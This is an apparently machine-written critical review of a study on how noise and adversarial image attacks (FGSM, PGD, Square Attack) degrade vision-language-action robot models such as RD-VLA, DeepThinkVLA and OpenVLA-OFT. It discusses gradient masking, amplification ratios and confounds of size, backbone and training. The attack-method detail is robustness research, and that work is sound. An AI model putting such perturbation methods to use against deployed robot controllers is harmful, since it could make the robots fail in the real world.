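Trinh and colleagues computed the FGSM perturbations for RD-VLA on DeepThinkVLA, so RD-VLA's FGSM results are not comparable with their other rows. At 8/255, RD-VLA scored 65.2% and DeepThinkVLA 55.8%, but this doesn't mean that RD-VLA is more robust. They skipped a white-box FGSM attack on RD-VLA because PGD is the stronger attack. PGD made RD-VLA fail every episode, even at half the usual budget.

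Changing the object names in DeepThinkVLA's plan did far less harm than PGD. The other two models have no written plan to change, so the study has reasoning-stage results only for DeepThinkVLA.

### Command noise affects all three models in a similar way

The researchers added noise to the motor commands for the arm's movement but not to those for the gripper. At σ = 0.1, every model still succeeded in at least 76% of episodes, but at σ = 0.5, none succeeded in more than 9%. The researchers tested no noise levels in between, so the drop could be sudden or gradual.

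As in Guo and colleagues' tests, noise added after the action heads reveals little about them, but it does help explain RD-VLA's collapse under image noise. With command noise at σ = 0.1, RD-VLA kept 85% of its clean success rate, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT (83%) and somewhat less than DeepThinkVLA (93%). This suggests that RD-VLA is not unusually bad at recovering from small movement errors, so the disturbed images probably cause larger or more consistent errors in its commands than random noise does.

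### Amplification ratios

The measured changes in the commands support this. Under image noise of σ = 0.2, the average change was 0.112 for OpenVLA-OFT, 0.368 for DeepThinkVLA and 0.922 for RD-VLA. Dividing by 0.2 gives amplification ratios of 0.56, 1.84 and 4.61.

The ratios rank the models differently than their success rates do. DeepThinkVLA's commands changed more than three times as much as OpenVLA-OFT's, but DeepThinkVLA succeeded at least as often. Across 7,752 pairs of clean and disturbed episodes, larger changes in the commands correlated with lower success (r = −0.67). If the relationship is linear, the size of the change accounts for about 45% of the variation in success.

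Each ratio covers a whole model, from pixels to command, so the encoder, the backbone, the loop or a combination of them could account for RD-VLA's ratio being about eight times OpenVLA-OFT's.

### Why FGSM and PGD rank the models differently

Under FGSM at 8/255, OpenVLA-OFT looks much more robust than DeepThinkVLA, with a success rate of 83.5% against 55.8%. Under PGD at the same budget, the order reverses, with DeepThinkVLA at 49.8% and OpenVLA-OFT at 18.2%. DeepThinkVLA leads under PGD in all four suites, though its lead is small on Long (18.0% against 11.3%).

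FGSM's single step, taken at the full budget, works well if the harm score keeps rising in that direction. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that the harm from shifting a group of pixels by d brightness steps is

4d − d²

At d = 0 the gradient is positive, so FGSM moves straight to d = 8, where the harm is −32 and the attack helps the robot. PGD first moves to d = 2, where the harm reaches its maximum of 4. It stops there because the gradient is zero.

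Raising the FGSM budget from 4/255 to 16/255 barely changed OpenVLA-OFT's success rate, which went from 83.8% to 84.5%. This is consistent with FGSM stepping in a poor direction, so that a larger step doesn't help the attacker. PGD recomputes the direction after every small step and reduced the success rate far more.

FGSM may have lowered task success even less than the average suggests. On the Long suite, success rates under FGSM varied widely between the three seeds, and the published mean and spread are consistent with one run near 0% and two near 85%. Without the run near 0%, the average under FGSM would be about 91%.

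If the three models had been tested only with FGSM, OpenVLA-OFT would therefore have appeared the safest, but its success rate under PGD is below 20%.

### Checks for misleading gradients

Attacks like FGSM can also fail because of gradient masking, in which harmful inputs exist but the attacker can't find them by following the model's gradients. Trinh and colleagues ran two checks for this on OpenVLA-OFT and concluded that masking was not the explanation.

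In one check, they made two slightly altered copies of the image at each step, shifted by up to two pixels and a little brighter or darker, and averaged their gradients. Averaging should help if the gradient changes erratically from one image to the next. The table shows OpenVLA-OFT's success rates at 8/255.

| Suite | FGSM | FGSM, averaged | PGD-10 | PGD-10, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.3% | 98.0% | 40.0% | 40.7% |
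| Spatial | 86.7% | 82.7% | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Goal | 91.3% | 94.0% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| Long | 56.7% | 86.0% | 11.3% | 7.3% |

Averaging changed each attack's result by four points or less on three suites, and the gap between FGSM and PGD remained between 57 and 84 points on all four. These figures don't support the paper's claim that averaging narrowed the gap to four points or less on those three suites.

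Averaging two gradients didn't make FGSM effective. This is some evidence that erratic gradients aren't why it failed, but two copies are very few. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that other studies normally use 8 to 16 and that their test isn't conclusive.

The other check was *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which doesn't use gradients, so masked gradients don't affect it. It changes square regions at random positions in the image and searches for changes that raise the harm score. After 100 queries to the model, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 95.5% of episodes.

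If gradient masking were the problem, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, should have done better than PGD, which does. It did much worse, but it had only 100 queries. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) suggests 100,000 or more samples when searching for adversarial inputs purely at random. Square Attack is more efficient than random search, but PGD had already shown that harmful images are common within a perturbation limit of 8/255, so if Square Attack had the same limit, its failure to find them mostly shows that 100 queries were too few.

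### Curvature in the action head?

Trinh and colleagues think that the harm score curves sharply because of OpenVLA-OFT's regression head, and they distinguish this from gradient masking. The distinction is partly a matter of terminology, because *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) uses "gradient masking" to include cases where an image classifier's harm score curves so sharply near the original image that one-step attacks fail.

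The researchers haven't measured the curvature, and another of their experiments casts doubt on the role of the head. They attacked the public version of OpenVLA, which has a token head, on SimplerEnv, a different set of simulated tasks. PGD again did more damage than FGSM, by an average of 17 points over three tasks. In one task, moving an object near another, FGSM raised the robot's success rate by 6.7 points while PGD lowered it by 20. So FGSM can do badly even without a regression head. A regression head may still make FGSM less effective, since the gap between the two attacks was 65 points for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO.

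(They left out a fourth SimplerEnv task, picking up a Coke can, because the robot succeeded only 10% of the time without an attack. FGSM and PGD raised its success by 28 and 33 points, apparently by breaking up whatever the robot was doing wrong.)

### The attack on DeepThinkVLA may have been weak

Gradient problems matter more for DeepThinkVLA because it did best under PGD. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists it as a warning sign when a one-step attack beats an iterative one, since the iterative attack has probably got stuck. DeepThinkVLA came close to this at 4/255, where it succeeded in 75.0% of episodes under FGSM and 75.5% under PGD, so PGD's nine extra steps did not help the attacker. At 8/255, the extra steps lowered the model's success rate by six percentage points.

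One innocent explanation is that the harm score may be nearly linear around DeepThinkVLA's images, so one step would already find most of the damage. But the attack's objective was also poorly chosen. It only made the original action tokens less likely, so the attack could score well by moving a command to a neighbouring bin, as the ordinary classifier attack on OpenVLA could. DeepThinkVLA has 2,048 bins for each command value, so on a scale from −1 to 1 this would change the command by only about 0.001.

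The FGSM attack also held the clean plan fixed, and the PGD attack may have done so too. An attack that optimised the plan and the movement together, as TRAP does on other models, might do more harm.

Another experiment in the study shows that a stronger attack exists within the same budget. Trinh and colleagues added a penalty for unusual movements to PGD's objective to make the attack harder to detect. On the Object suite, the penalty lowered DeepThinkVLA's success from 68.0% to 48.7%, even though such a restriction would normally weaken an attack. The difference is too large to be chance with 150 episodes each. On Spatial, the penalty made almost no difference.

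DeepThinkVLA's worst-case success rate at this attack budget is therefore lower than the 49.8% measured under PGD. It might still be more robust than OpenVLA-OFT, whose success rate was 18.2%, but the two attacks may not have come equally close to the worst case.

### Does the loop make errors grow?

RD-VLA's loop is an obvious suspect. If each pass magnifies an error slightly, twelve passes could magnify it a lot. Trinh and colleagues turned this into a prediction. RD-VLA's amplification ratio under image noise is about 8.2 times OpenVLA-OFT's. If the loop alone caused the difference, and each of its twelve passes multiplied the error by the same factor m, then

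m¹² = 8.2, so m ≈ 1.19

Going from 8 passes to 12 would multiply the error by 1.19⁴, or about 2. The researchers tested this by running RD-VLA with different numbers of passes under PGD-10 at 8/255.

| Passes | Clean success | Success under PGD | Amplification ratio ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 48.7 |
| 8 | 88.0% | 0.0% | 48.7 |
| 12 | 89.2% | 0.0% | 49.0 |

The ratio increased by 0.5% between 8 and 12 passes instead of doubling. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the amplification is a fixed property of the architecture and doesn't build up from pass to pass. They locate it in the vision encoder and in the state the loop settles on.

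RD-VLA's success under this attack was zero at every depth in the table, so running fewer passes doesn't protect it. The conclusion about how errors grow is much less certain.

### The output had already reached its limit

The study's appendix also gives the average change in RD-VLA's commands under PGD at two budgets, with 12 passes. The paper reports the ratio ρ only for 8/255; the value for 4/255 is calculated here from the paper's figures.

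| Budget | Change in command | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.510 | 1.510 × 255/4 ≈ 96 |
| 8/255 | 1.536 | 1.536 × 255/8 ≈ 49 |

Doubling the attacker's budget raised the change in the command by only 1.7%, because the commands were already about as wrong as this attack could make them. The ratio of that change to the budget therefore fell by about half.

This undermines the loop-depth test. Under the hypothesis, four more passes would double the error. But when the researchers doubled the disturbance in the image, the change in the commands stayed almost the same. Doubling the error inside the loop could have just as little effect, so the ratio could stay flat at this budget even if smaller errors grow with each pass.

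Trinh and colleagues suggest that the saturation occurs because a large enough disturbance pushes the loop towards the same wrong output regardless of the disturbance's size. They take the saturation as support for a fixed amplification. It is consistent with that, but a loop that magnifies small errors would also saturate once the errors became large.

They measured the change by comparing the commands from a clean episode with those from an attacked one, step by step, which makes saturation more likely. The gripper's positions in the two episodes differed by a total of about 74 metres. If that is the sum of the distances at each step, the gripper was on average at least 25 centimetres from where it would have been, since an episode has at most 300 steps. At that distance, the camera shows a different scene, and even an undisturbed model would give different commands. So the change of about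 1.5 largely reflects the difference between a successful episode and a failed one. All the attacked episodes failed at every depth, so it isn't surprising that this number stayed the same.

The prediction itself is also doubtful, because the factor of 1.19 comes from random noise and the test used PGD. RD-VLA's ratio was 4.61 under random noise and more than ten times as large under PGD.

### A loop that has settled

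Even without saturation, comparing 8 passes with 12 would reveal little about a loop that has nearly finished its work by the eighth pass. In Tur and colleagues' tests, success was 92.6% with 8 passes and 93.0% with 12. They also tried stopping the loop once the squared change in the movement from one pass to the next fell below 0.0001, and this happened after 10.6 passes on average. They had trained the model with a random number of passes, centred on about 32, so that it would settle on a stable result. (Trinh and colleagues describe it as trained at 12.)

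The disturbed image features also enter the loop on every pass, and not only at the start. A simple model shows why this matters. Let e be the error in the scratchpad, and suppose that each pass halves the existing error and adds a new error of 1 from the image features:

e_k = 0.5 · e_{k−1} + 1

Starting from zero, the error is 1 after one pass, 1.5 after two, 1.875 after four, 1.992 after eight and 1.9995 after twelve. The loop has doubled the error it received on the first pass, but the ratio between 12 passes and 8 is 1.004, very close to the measured 1.005. A flat ratio at that depth therefore doesn't rule out a loop that accumulates errors in its first few passes. (This example would still show growth of about 7% between 4 and 12 passes, where the study found less than 1%, but saturation could hide a difference of that size.)

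A better test would use disturbances small enough that doubling them roughly doubles the change in the command. Moderate image noise might work, since RD-VLA still succeeds in about half of episodes at σ = 0.1. The researchers would compare commands for single images instead of whole episodes, start from the same random scratchpad each time, and run the model with one, two and three passes. They could also record the error in the scratchpad after each pass, relative to the size of the scratchpad's values.

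### Latent reasoning outside robotics

Other models that reason without words are also fragile, but the damage doesn't always come through the reasoning. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models on maths problems and questions about images. One of them, LVR, computes a series of internal vectors before answering a question about an image. On one set of questions, PGD with a budget of 4/255 lowered its accuracy from 72.0% to 0.3%. Qwen2.5-VL, the model it builds on, reasons in words and fell from 42.0% to 8.7%.

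The researchers then swapped LVR's reasoning vectors between the clean and attacked runs. Accuracy was still zero with an attacked image and the clean vectors, and still 72.0% with a clean image and the attacked vectors. Replacing the vectors with zeros made no difference either. LVR was extremely fragile, but the attack didn't work through its latent reasoning, which hardly affected the answers. The researchers suspect that the attack changes the answer the model favours before the reasoning starts.

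The same experiment gave a different result for CODI, which solves maths problems in text. An attack lowered its accuracy from 56.0% to 2.7%, and restoring the clean reasoning vectors raised it to 25.7%, so a good part of the damage passes through the latent reasoning.

RD-VLA can't be quite like LVR, because it succeeds only 8.4% of the time with a single pass, so the loop clearly affects what the robot does. But the layers after the loop also receive the backbone's features directly, so a disturbance has a second way to reach the command. Researchers could compare the two routes by inserting the final scratchpad from a clean image into a run on the attacked image. If the command stayed wrong, the direct route would be enough to cause the error. If it returned to normal, the damage would have to pass through the scratchpad, though the loop might only be passing on an error that the encoder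 or the backbone had already amplified.

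## Can backbone, parameter count or downstream sensitivity explain the gap instead?

Backbone, parameter count and downstream sensitivity could explain at least part of the gap. RD-VLA, the model that collapsed under image noise, differs from the other two in its language model, size, action head and training, as well as its reasoning loop. On one benchmark, another model of the same size that has no loop did almost as badly under sensor noise.

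In their main text, Trinh and colleagues attribute the gap to the type of reasoning and describe four controls as "ruling out backbone, scale, action head, and training data". But in their limitations section, they acknowledge that "backbone, scale, training data, and action head are confounded with reasoning family", since they tested only one model of each type. The evidence behind the controls supports this more cautious statement.

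The study's three random seeds vary the test episodes, not the training, so its small p-values show that these particular trained models differ but don't explain why.

### The same encoders with a different language model

Trinh and colleagues describe both RD-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT as having a Prismatic backbone. Under image noise of σ = 0.2, RD-VLA lost 74.3 percentage points and OpenVLA-OFT lost 7.5, so the researchers conclude that the backbone alone can't explain the gap.

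However, Prismatic is a recipe for joining vision encoders to a language model, and the language model can vary. RD-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT both use SigLIP and DINOv2 as encoders, but RD-VLA connects them to a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, while OpenVLA-OFT uses the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The encoders' weights also differ, because Tur and colleagues kept them frozen when training RD-VLA, whereas fine-tuning changed them in OpenVLA-OFT.

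The comparison weakens Trinh and colleagues' suggestion that OpenVLA-OFT resists noise because its two encoders dampen it. RD-VLA has the same two encoders, so the choice of encoders can't explain the difference between the models, though differences in the encoders' weights might.

The number of cameras can't explain the gap either, because both models have a main camera and a wrist camera. This match is useful because the second view can greatly affect the success rate. In *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 75.8% of episodes under sensor noise with its wrist camera and 49.9% without it.

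Other models with OpenVLA-OFT's type of backbone are fragile without any loop. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists success rates under the same sensor noise of 15.2% for OpenVLA and 21.2% for UniVLA. Both combine SigLIP and DINOv2 with Llama 2. UniVLA succeeds in about 95% of undisturbed episodes, so it lost about 74 points, as many as RD-VLA lost in the Gaussian noise test. (The noise in LIBERO-Plus is mostly blur and fog, so the tests are not the same.)

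This supports the claim that backbone type doesn't determine how robust a model is. But it also shows that a model can lose this much without a loop, so RD-VLA's loss alone isn't evidence against its loop.

### Does vulnerability follow size?

The argument against parameter count is that the ranking by vulnerability doesn't match the ranking by size.

| Model | Parameters | Success lost under noise, σ = 0.2 | Amplification ratio |
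|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 7.5 points | 0.56 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 3 billion | 0.3 points | 1.84 |
| RD-VLA | 0.5 billion | 74.3 points | 4.61 |

If size alone determined robustness, DeepThinkVLA should have lost more than OpenVLA-OFT. The noise results are only weak evidence against this, because the two models' success rates differ by just 3.7 points and that difference could be due to chance (Trinh and colleagues report a corrected p-value of 0.30). The PGD results are firmer evidence against a simple ranking by size, since DeepThinkVLA did much better than OpenVLA-OFT, although the attack on DeepThinkVLA may have been weaker.

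Even a clear mismatch between size and robustness would show only that size isn't the sole cause. A small language model could make RD-VLA fragile while something unrelated makes DeepThinkVLA more robust than OpenVLA-OFT. The smallest model is still by far the least robust, and the amplification ratio decreases as model size increases, with the largest model changing its commands least. Three models would line up this way by chance one time in six, so this match is also weak evidence.

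A better test varies size and keeps the rest of the model fixed. Sun and colleagues trained models with small, medium and large vision and language parts, all with a FAST token head and no reasoning stage. The table shows the models' success rates under the sensor noise in LIBERO-Plus.

| Vision part | Small language part | Medium language part | Large language part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.0% | 0.1% | 39.5% |
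| Medium | 3.2% | 8.9% | 17.1% |
| Large | 5.9% | 18.1% | – |

In every row, the models with larger language parts did better. The smallest model still succeeded in 53.3% of episodes under new lighting and 54.4% with new backgrounds, so it was particularly vulnerable to noise. A small model can therefore fail badly under noise without a loop. Enlarging the vision part had no consistent effect. Among models with the large language part, the one with the larger vision part scored 17.1%, compared with 39.5% for the one with the smaller vision part.

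These rates partly reflect how well each model performs the undisturbed tasks, and FAST was the weakest type of head in that study. A small model with a continuous head might hold up better.

In *ScaleVLA* (2026), however, larger backbones brought no steady gain between 2 and 32 billion parameters. The paper fits the same action head to frozen backbones and tests them on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects and surroundings. Average success was 23.3% and 29.3% for two backbones with 2 billion parameters, 31.3% for one with 8 billion, and 22.8% and 30.1% for two with 32 billion. Only the 552-billion-parameter backbone did clearly better, at 45.1%. But the experiment included no image noise and no backbone as small as RD-VLA's, so it would miss a weakness that affects only very small models.

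### A last layer that shrinks everything

Trinh and colleagues rule out the action head because RD-VLA's last layer has a spectral norm of 0.091. A matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any vector. If h is the list of features that reaches the layer, W its weights and Δh a disturbance, then

‖W·Δh‖ ≤ 0.091 · ‖Δh‖

A disturbance of length 1 can therefore change the command by at most 0.091. They call the layer a contraction and infer that the amplification happens before it.

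The same matrix also shrinks the signal, so a layer that shrinks the disturbance can still make it larger relative to the signal, which is what matters for the robot. As an invented example, suppose the features have a length of 10 and the disturbance a length of 1, or 10% of the signal. If the layer multiplies both by 0.09, the disturbance is still 10% of the signal. If the layer multiplies the disturbance by 0.09 but the signal, which lies in a different direction, by only 0.03, the disturbance grows to 30% of the signal.

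The value of 0.091 also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In the design by Tur and colleagues, a normalisation step just before the last layer rescales the 896 features so that their mean square is 1. If we ignore the learned weights in that step, the feature vector always has length √896, or about 30. The layer can then produce commands of length up to 0.091 × 30 = 2.7, which is enough to move the arm. Doubling the features and halving the layer's weights would halve the norm without changing the robot's movement.

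Image noise changed RD-VLA's commands by 0.922 on average. If the recorded commands are on the same scale as the last layer's output, that layer's norm of 0.091 means the features must have shifted by at least 0.922 / 0.091, or about 10, which is a third of their total length. So the features were already badly wrong when they reached the last layer. The cause could be the encoders, Qwen2.5, the loop or the layers just after the loop. Some of the shift could also come from the arm being in a different position, since the measurements compare whole episodes.

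This rules out only the final layer as the cause. In RD-VLA's original design, the whole loop is part of the action head, so ruling out the head requires ruling out the loop too.

Differences between heads may also be large enough to matter. *RawVLA* (2026) compares two models, Qwen3-OFT and Qwen3-PI, names that other work uses for a regression head and a flow-matching head. Qwen3-OFT succeeds in 97.75% of undisturbed LIBERO episodes and Qwen3-PI in 97.65%. With image contrast set to 0.34, where 1 is normal, Qwen3-OFT's success rate is 15.5% and Qwen3-PI's is 96.5%.

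Attributing that whole gap to the action head would be rash. Qwen3-OFT's success stayed between 14.7% and 16.3% at five perturbation strengths from 0.34 to 12, although stronger perturbations should have reduced it more. Something else about how the perturbed episodes ran may have caused most of the drop.

### OpenVLA-OFT's bound of 855.8

For OpenVLA-OFT, Trinh and colleagues calculated a bound for the whole action head by multiplying the largest stretch of each of its four parts:

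22.67 × 9.00 × 9.15 × 0.46 ≈ 856

The two middle parts add their output to their input, so each can stretch a vector by at most 1 plus its spectral norm. The paper calls this bound loose and contrasts it with the measured ratio of 0.56 for the entire model.

It almost certainly is loose, because random noise is very unlikely to lie in the direction that each part in turn stretches most.

But the two numbers also have different units, so their ratio doesn't measure how loose the bound is. The bound of 855.8 applies to the length of a change in the command divided by the length of the change in the head's 28,672 input features. The 0.56 is the change in the command divided by σ, the typical change in one pixel value. Dividing instead by the length of the noise across one whole camera image, about 78, gives 0.112 / 78, or 0.0014. That figure still includes the effects of the encoder and the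 backbone, which may shrink the noise before it reaches the head. To test the bound, researchers would have to measure how much the head's input features change.

The paper's table lists this bound alongside factors of 0.0908 for RD-VLA and 0.001 for DeepThinkVLA. The RD-VLA figure covers only one layer. The DeepThinkVLA figure is the width of one of its 2,048 bins, which doesn't limit amplification because a tiny disturbance can switch the choice between two distant bins. If the three numbers were comparable, OpenVLA-OFT's head would be the most dangerous by a factor of more than 9,000, yet OpenVLA-OFT resists noise far better than RD-VLA.

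### Where the factor of 8.22 comes from

Trinh and colleagues estimate that RD-VLA's reasoning stage amplifies a disturbance 8.22 times. They get this by dividing RD-VLA's amplification ratio by OpenVLA-OFT's, 4.61 / 0.56. If the amplification ratio is the product of a vision factor V, a reasoning factor R and an action factor A, the calculation is

8.22 = (V_RD / V_OFT) × (R_RD / R_OFT) × (A_RD / A_OFT)

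They set R_OFT to 1 because OpenVLA-OFT has no reasoning stage. R_RD then equals 8.22 only if V × A is the same in both models, and nobody has measured whether it is. If RD-VLA's vision and action stages together passed on 8.22 times as much of the disturbance as OpenVLA-OFT's, the same data would give an R_RD of 1.

The paper's own action factors, A_RD = 0.0908 and A_OFT = 855.8, would give an absurdly large reasoning factor of about 77,000 if the vision factors were equal.

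Setting R_OFT to 1 is also a problem, because the reasoning factor in the study's formula has to include the language backbone, and OpenVLA-OFT's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 is very unlikely to pass on every disturbance unchanged. The 8.22 figure is therefore a comparison of Qwen2.5 plus a loop with Llama 2 alone, so any difference in sensitivity between the two language models is attributed to the loop.

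Trinh and colleagues also argue against downstream sensitivity on the grounds that success doesn't follow the amplification ratios. The comparison of DeepThinkVLA with OpenVLA-OFT does show that the size of the change in the commands doesn't fully determine success. But it can't rule out RD-VLA's later stages as a cause, because RD-VLA has both the highest ratio and the lowest success. The argument is also in some tension with the paper's main claim that RD-VLA fails because its reasoning stage amplifies disturbances.

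### No test of the training data

No test in the study rules out training data as an explanation in RD-VLA's case. The appendix lists "different fine-tuning procedures and data augmentation" among the factors that vary between the models, then discusses the backbone, parameter count and action head in turn. Only one of the experiments behind the four controls holds training constant, and it compares DeepThinkVLA with itself.

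Differences in training are a plausible explanation for the gap. In Huang and colleagues' tests, adding images from a second camera position to π0.5's training raised its success rate by 63 points when the camera was moved, without any change to the architecture. Differences in image augmentation alone could therefore produce a gap close to the one between RD-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT.

The two models have different training histories. OpenVLA-OFT inherits OpenVLA's earlier training on a large collection of robot recordings, while Tur and colleagues say RD-VLA started from a vision-language model from the MiniVLA project. They trained the language model with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights, and say they tuned the training settings very little. They wanted to study the loop and did not try to harden the model against noise.

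### Switching off the written plan

The cleanest control in the study uses DeepThinkVLA. Trinh and colleagues left its plan empty, so the model generated the movement directly. The backbone, parameter count, action head and weights stayed the same.

| DeepThinkVLA | Clean success | Success under noise, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| With its plan | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| With an empty plan | 92.7% | 91.2% |

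The 1.5-point difference under noise is not statistically significant (p = 0.35, or 0.59 with a test that suits the data better). An equivalence test ruled out an effect of more than 5 points in either direction. Across 700 matched pairs of episodes, the plan's estimated benefit was 1.4 points (95% interval −0.6 to 3.5). So the plan does little or nothing to protect DeepThinkVLA from this noise.

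But without the plan, DeepThinkVLA lost only 1.5 points to this noise, so the plan had almost no damage to prevent. The same experiment under PGD at 8/255, where the model loses 43 points, could show whether the plan helps or harms when the damage is large.

An empty plan is also unlike anything the model normally generates before it acts, as Trinh and colleagues acknowledge. If the empty plan itself slightly disrupts the model's actions, the test could overstate how useful real plans are. It would be fairer to test a version trained to act both with and without a plan.

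The result also undermines part of the argument about size. The appendix attributes DeepThinkVLA's good performance under noise to its plan correcting errors in meaning, and takes this as evidence that reasoning type matters more than scale. But the model did about as well with the plan switched off. Elsewhere, the paper suggests that DeepThinkVLA's small lead over OpenVLA-OFT comes from its backbone, a factor it says it has ruled out for RD-VLA.

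The test provides no evidence about RD-VLA's loop, and the researchers couldn't run an equivalent test by switching the loop off. RD-VLA rarely succeeds with a single pass even on clean images, so an attack could barely lower its success rate.

### A fragile loop or a weaker model?

Trinh and colleagues also ran their three models on LIBERO-Plus, drawing 16 tasks for each kind of disturbance and running 240 episodes per model. The table adds published results for VLA-Adapter, which has a 0.5-billion-parameter backbone, as RD-VLA does, but no loop. Its clean success rate comes from *VLA-Adapter* (2025) and the others from *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models*.

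| Disturbance | DeepThinkVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | RD-VLA | VLA-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.3% |
| Sensor noise | 88.8% | 78.8% | 15.0% | 25.7% |
| Camera position | 76.2% | 57.5% | 13.8% | 6.1% |
| Robot's starting position | 47.5% | 37.5% | 25.4% | 29.1% |
| Lighting | 90.0% | 97.5% | 41.7% | 56.5% |
| Instruction wording | 72.5% | 85.0% | 25.4% | 66.2% |
| Object layout (64 tasks) | 72.8% | 66.2% | 25.3% | 69.2% |
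| Background | 76.2% | 77.5% | 12.1% | 70.5% |

RD-VLA is the weakest of the study's three models in every row. Trinh and colleagues take this as support for a loop that amplifies disturbances. They point out that RD-VLA lost at least 30 points more than each of the others under six of the seven disturbances, and that the exception is the robot's starting position, where all three did badly. (The count of six relies on the larger sample of layouts. On the 16 tasks they had chosen in advance, RD-VLA's extra loss compared with OpenVLA-OFT was 23.8 points.)

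The same numbers could also come from a model that is weaker in general and learned its tasks in a way that fails when conditions change much. Such a model would do worst on nearly every test, and its deficit would shrink on disturbances that make the stronger models fail too. The instruction and the images both reach the loop through the backbone's features, so a fragile loop would produce a similar pattern, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two explanations.

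VLA-Adapter is a more useful comparison. It is a small model without a loop, yet it lost 72 points under sensor noise, close to RD-VLA's 78. The two also had similar results with moved cameras and new starting positions. Without further evidence, it is hard to attribute RD-VLA's failure under noise to its loop.

Size explains the other rows less well. VLA-Adapter kept most of its success with new backgrounds, layouts and wordings, whereas RD-VLA succeeded in at most a quarter of these episodes. The loop or RD-VLA's training could be the reason.

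The comparison between the two small models, RD-VLA and VLA-Adapter, is rough because the samples of tasks differ. OpenVLA-OFT appears in both sources, and its success rate with new backgrounds is 77.5% in one and 93.3% in the other. Gaps of 10 or 15 points between the small models therefore mean little, but the 58-point gap for backgrounds is too large to dismiss as an effect of the different samples.

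The stray file-name text that *Flex-π* found in the benchmark's instructions could explain some of the gap. RD-VLA performs poorly when instructions are reworded, so if the runs used the affected code, the extra text could also have lowered its scores under the other six disturbances.

Latent reasoning, or reasoning without words, does not necessarily make a model fragile. In *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models*, a latent-reasoning model called LaST0 succeeded in 77.5% of episodes under sensor noise and the paper's improved version succeeded in 88.3%, compared with 75.8% for OpenVLA-OFT. RD-VLA's particular loop could still make it fragile. *LoopVLA* also tests a model that repeatedly refines its internal state, so researchers could attack this second looped model in the same way as RD-VLA.

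### Separating the loop from model size

To separate the effect of reasoning from that of size, researchers need four models, large and small, each with and without a loop. The July 2026 study includes only two of them, OpenVLA-OFT (large, no loop) and RD-VLA (small, loop), which differ in both respects. The table shows how many points of success the other two would lose under noise according to each explanation. For simplicity, it assumes the models differ in no other way.

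| Explanation | Large, no loop (measured) | Small, loop (measured) | Small, no loop | Large, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small size does the damage | 7.5 | 74.3 | about 74 | about 7 |
| The loop does the damage | 7.5 | 74.3 | about 7 | about 74 |
| Either one is enough | 7.5 | 74.3 | about 74 | about 74 |
| Only the combination does it | 7.5 | 74.3 | about 7 | about 7 |

All four explanations fit the existing data equally well. VLA-Adapter's result under sensor noise favours the two that predict a small model without a loop would also fail, but that result comes from a different test and a model that was trained differently.

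Two small models without a loop, VLA-Adapter and MiniVLA, are available and would be quick to test with the study's Gaussian noise and PGD attacks. RD-VLA's language model comes from MiniVLA, and *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used a version of MiniVLA already trained on LIBERO. A cleaner test would be to retrain RD-VLA with an ordinary stack of layers in place of the loop and change nothing else.

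Building the large model with a loop would require attaching RD-VLA's action head to a 7-billion-parameter backbone and training it. This should be feasible because Tur and colleagues designed the head to work with any vision-language model that provides suitable internal features.

All four models should have the same encoders, demonstrations, image augmentation and cameras, and the same parts should be frozen in each. The backbone should also connect to the action head in the same way. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an 18.3-point gap on LIBERO-Plus between two models with frozen backbones, and attributes it to how the backbone's output reaches the rest of the model. However, the better model also received perfect information about where objects were, which may account for some of the gap. Researchers should train each of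 the four models several times, because two training runs of the same design can differ in robustness.

The disturbances also need to be mild, such as image noise of σ = 0.05 or 0.1 or PGD with a budget below 4/255, so that differences can still show.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (August 2026) releases a backbone built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and trained with three types of continuous action head at once so that new heads can use its features. It is therefore a good base for comparing a looped head with an ordinary one, but it comes in only one size and has no reasoning stage.

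*ScaleVLA*, from November 2026, compares backbones of different sizes. Three of them, with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters, belong to the same Cosmos-Reason2 family, and the researchers trained the same action head on each with the same data. The backbones are frozen, so their features for the training images have to be computed only once, and adding a looped head at each size would take relatively little compute. This would separate the effect of the loop from the effect of size at 2 billion parameters and above. But RD-VLA's language model is only a quarter as large as the smallest of these, so researchers would still have to train a model that small without a loop to find out whether its size alone makes it fragile.
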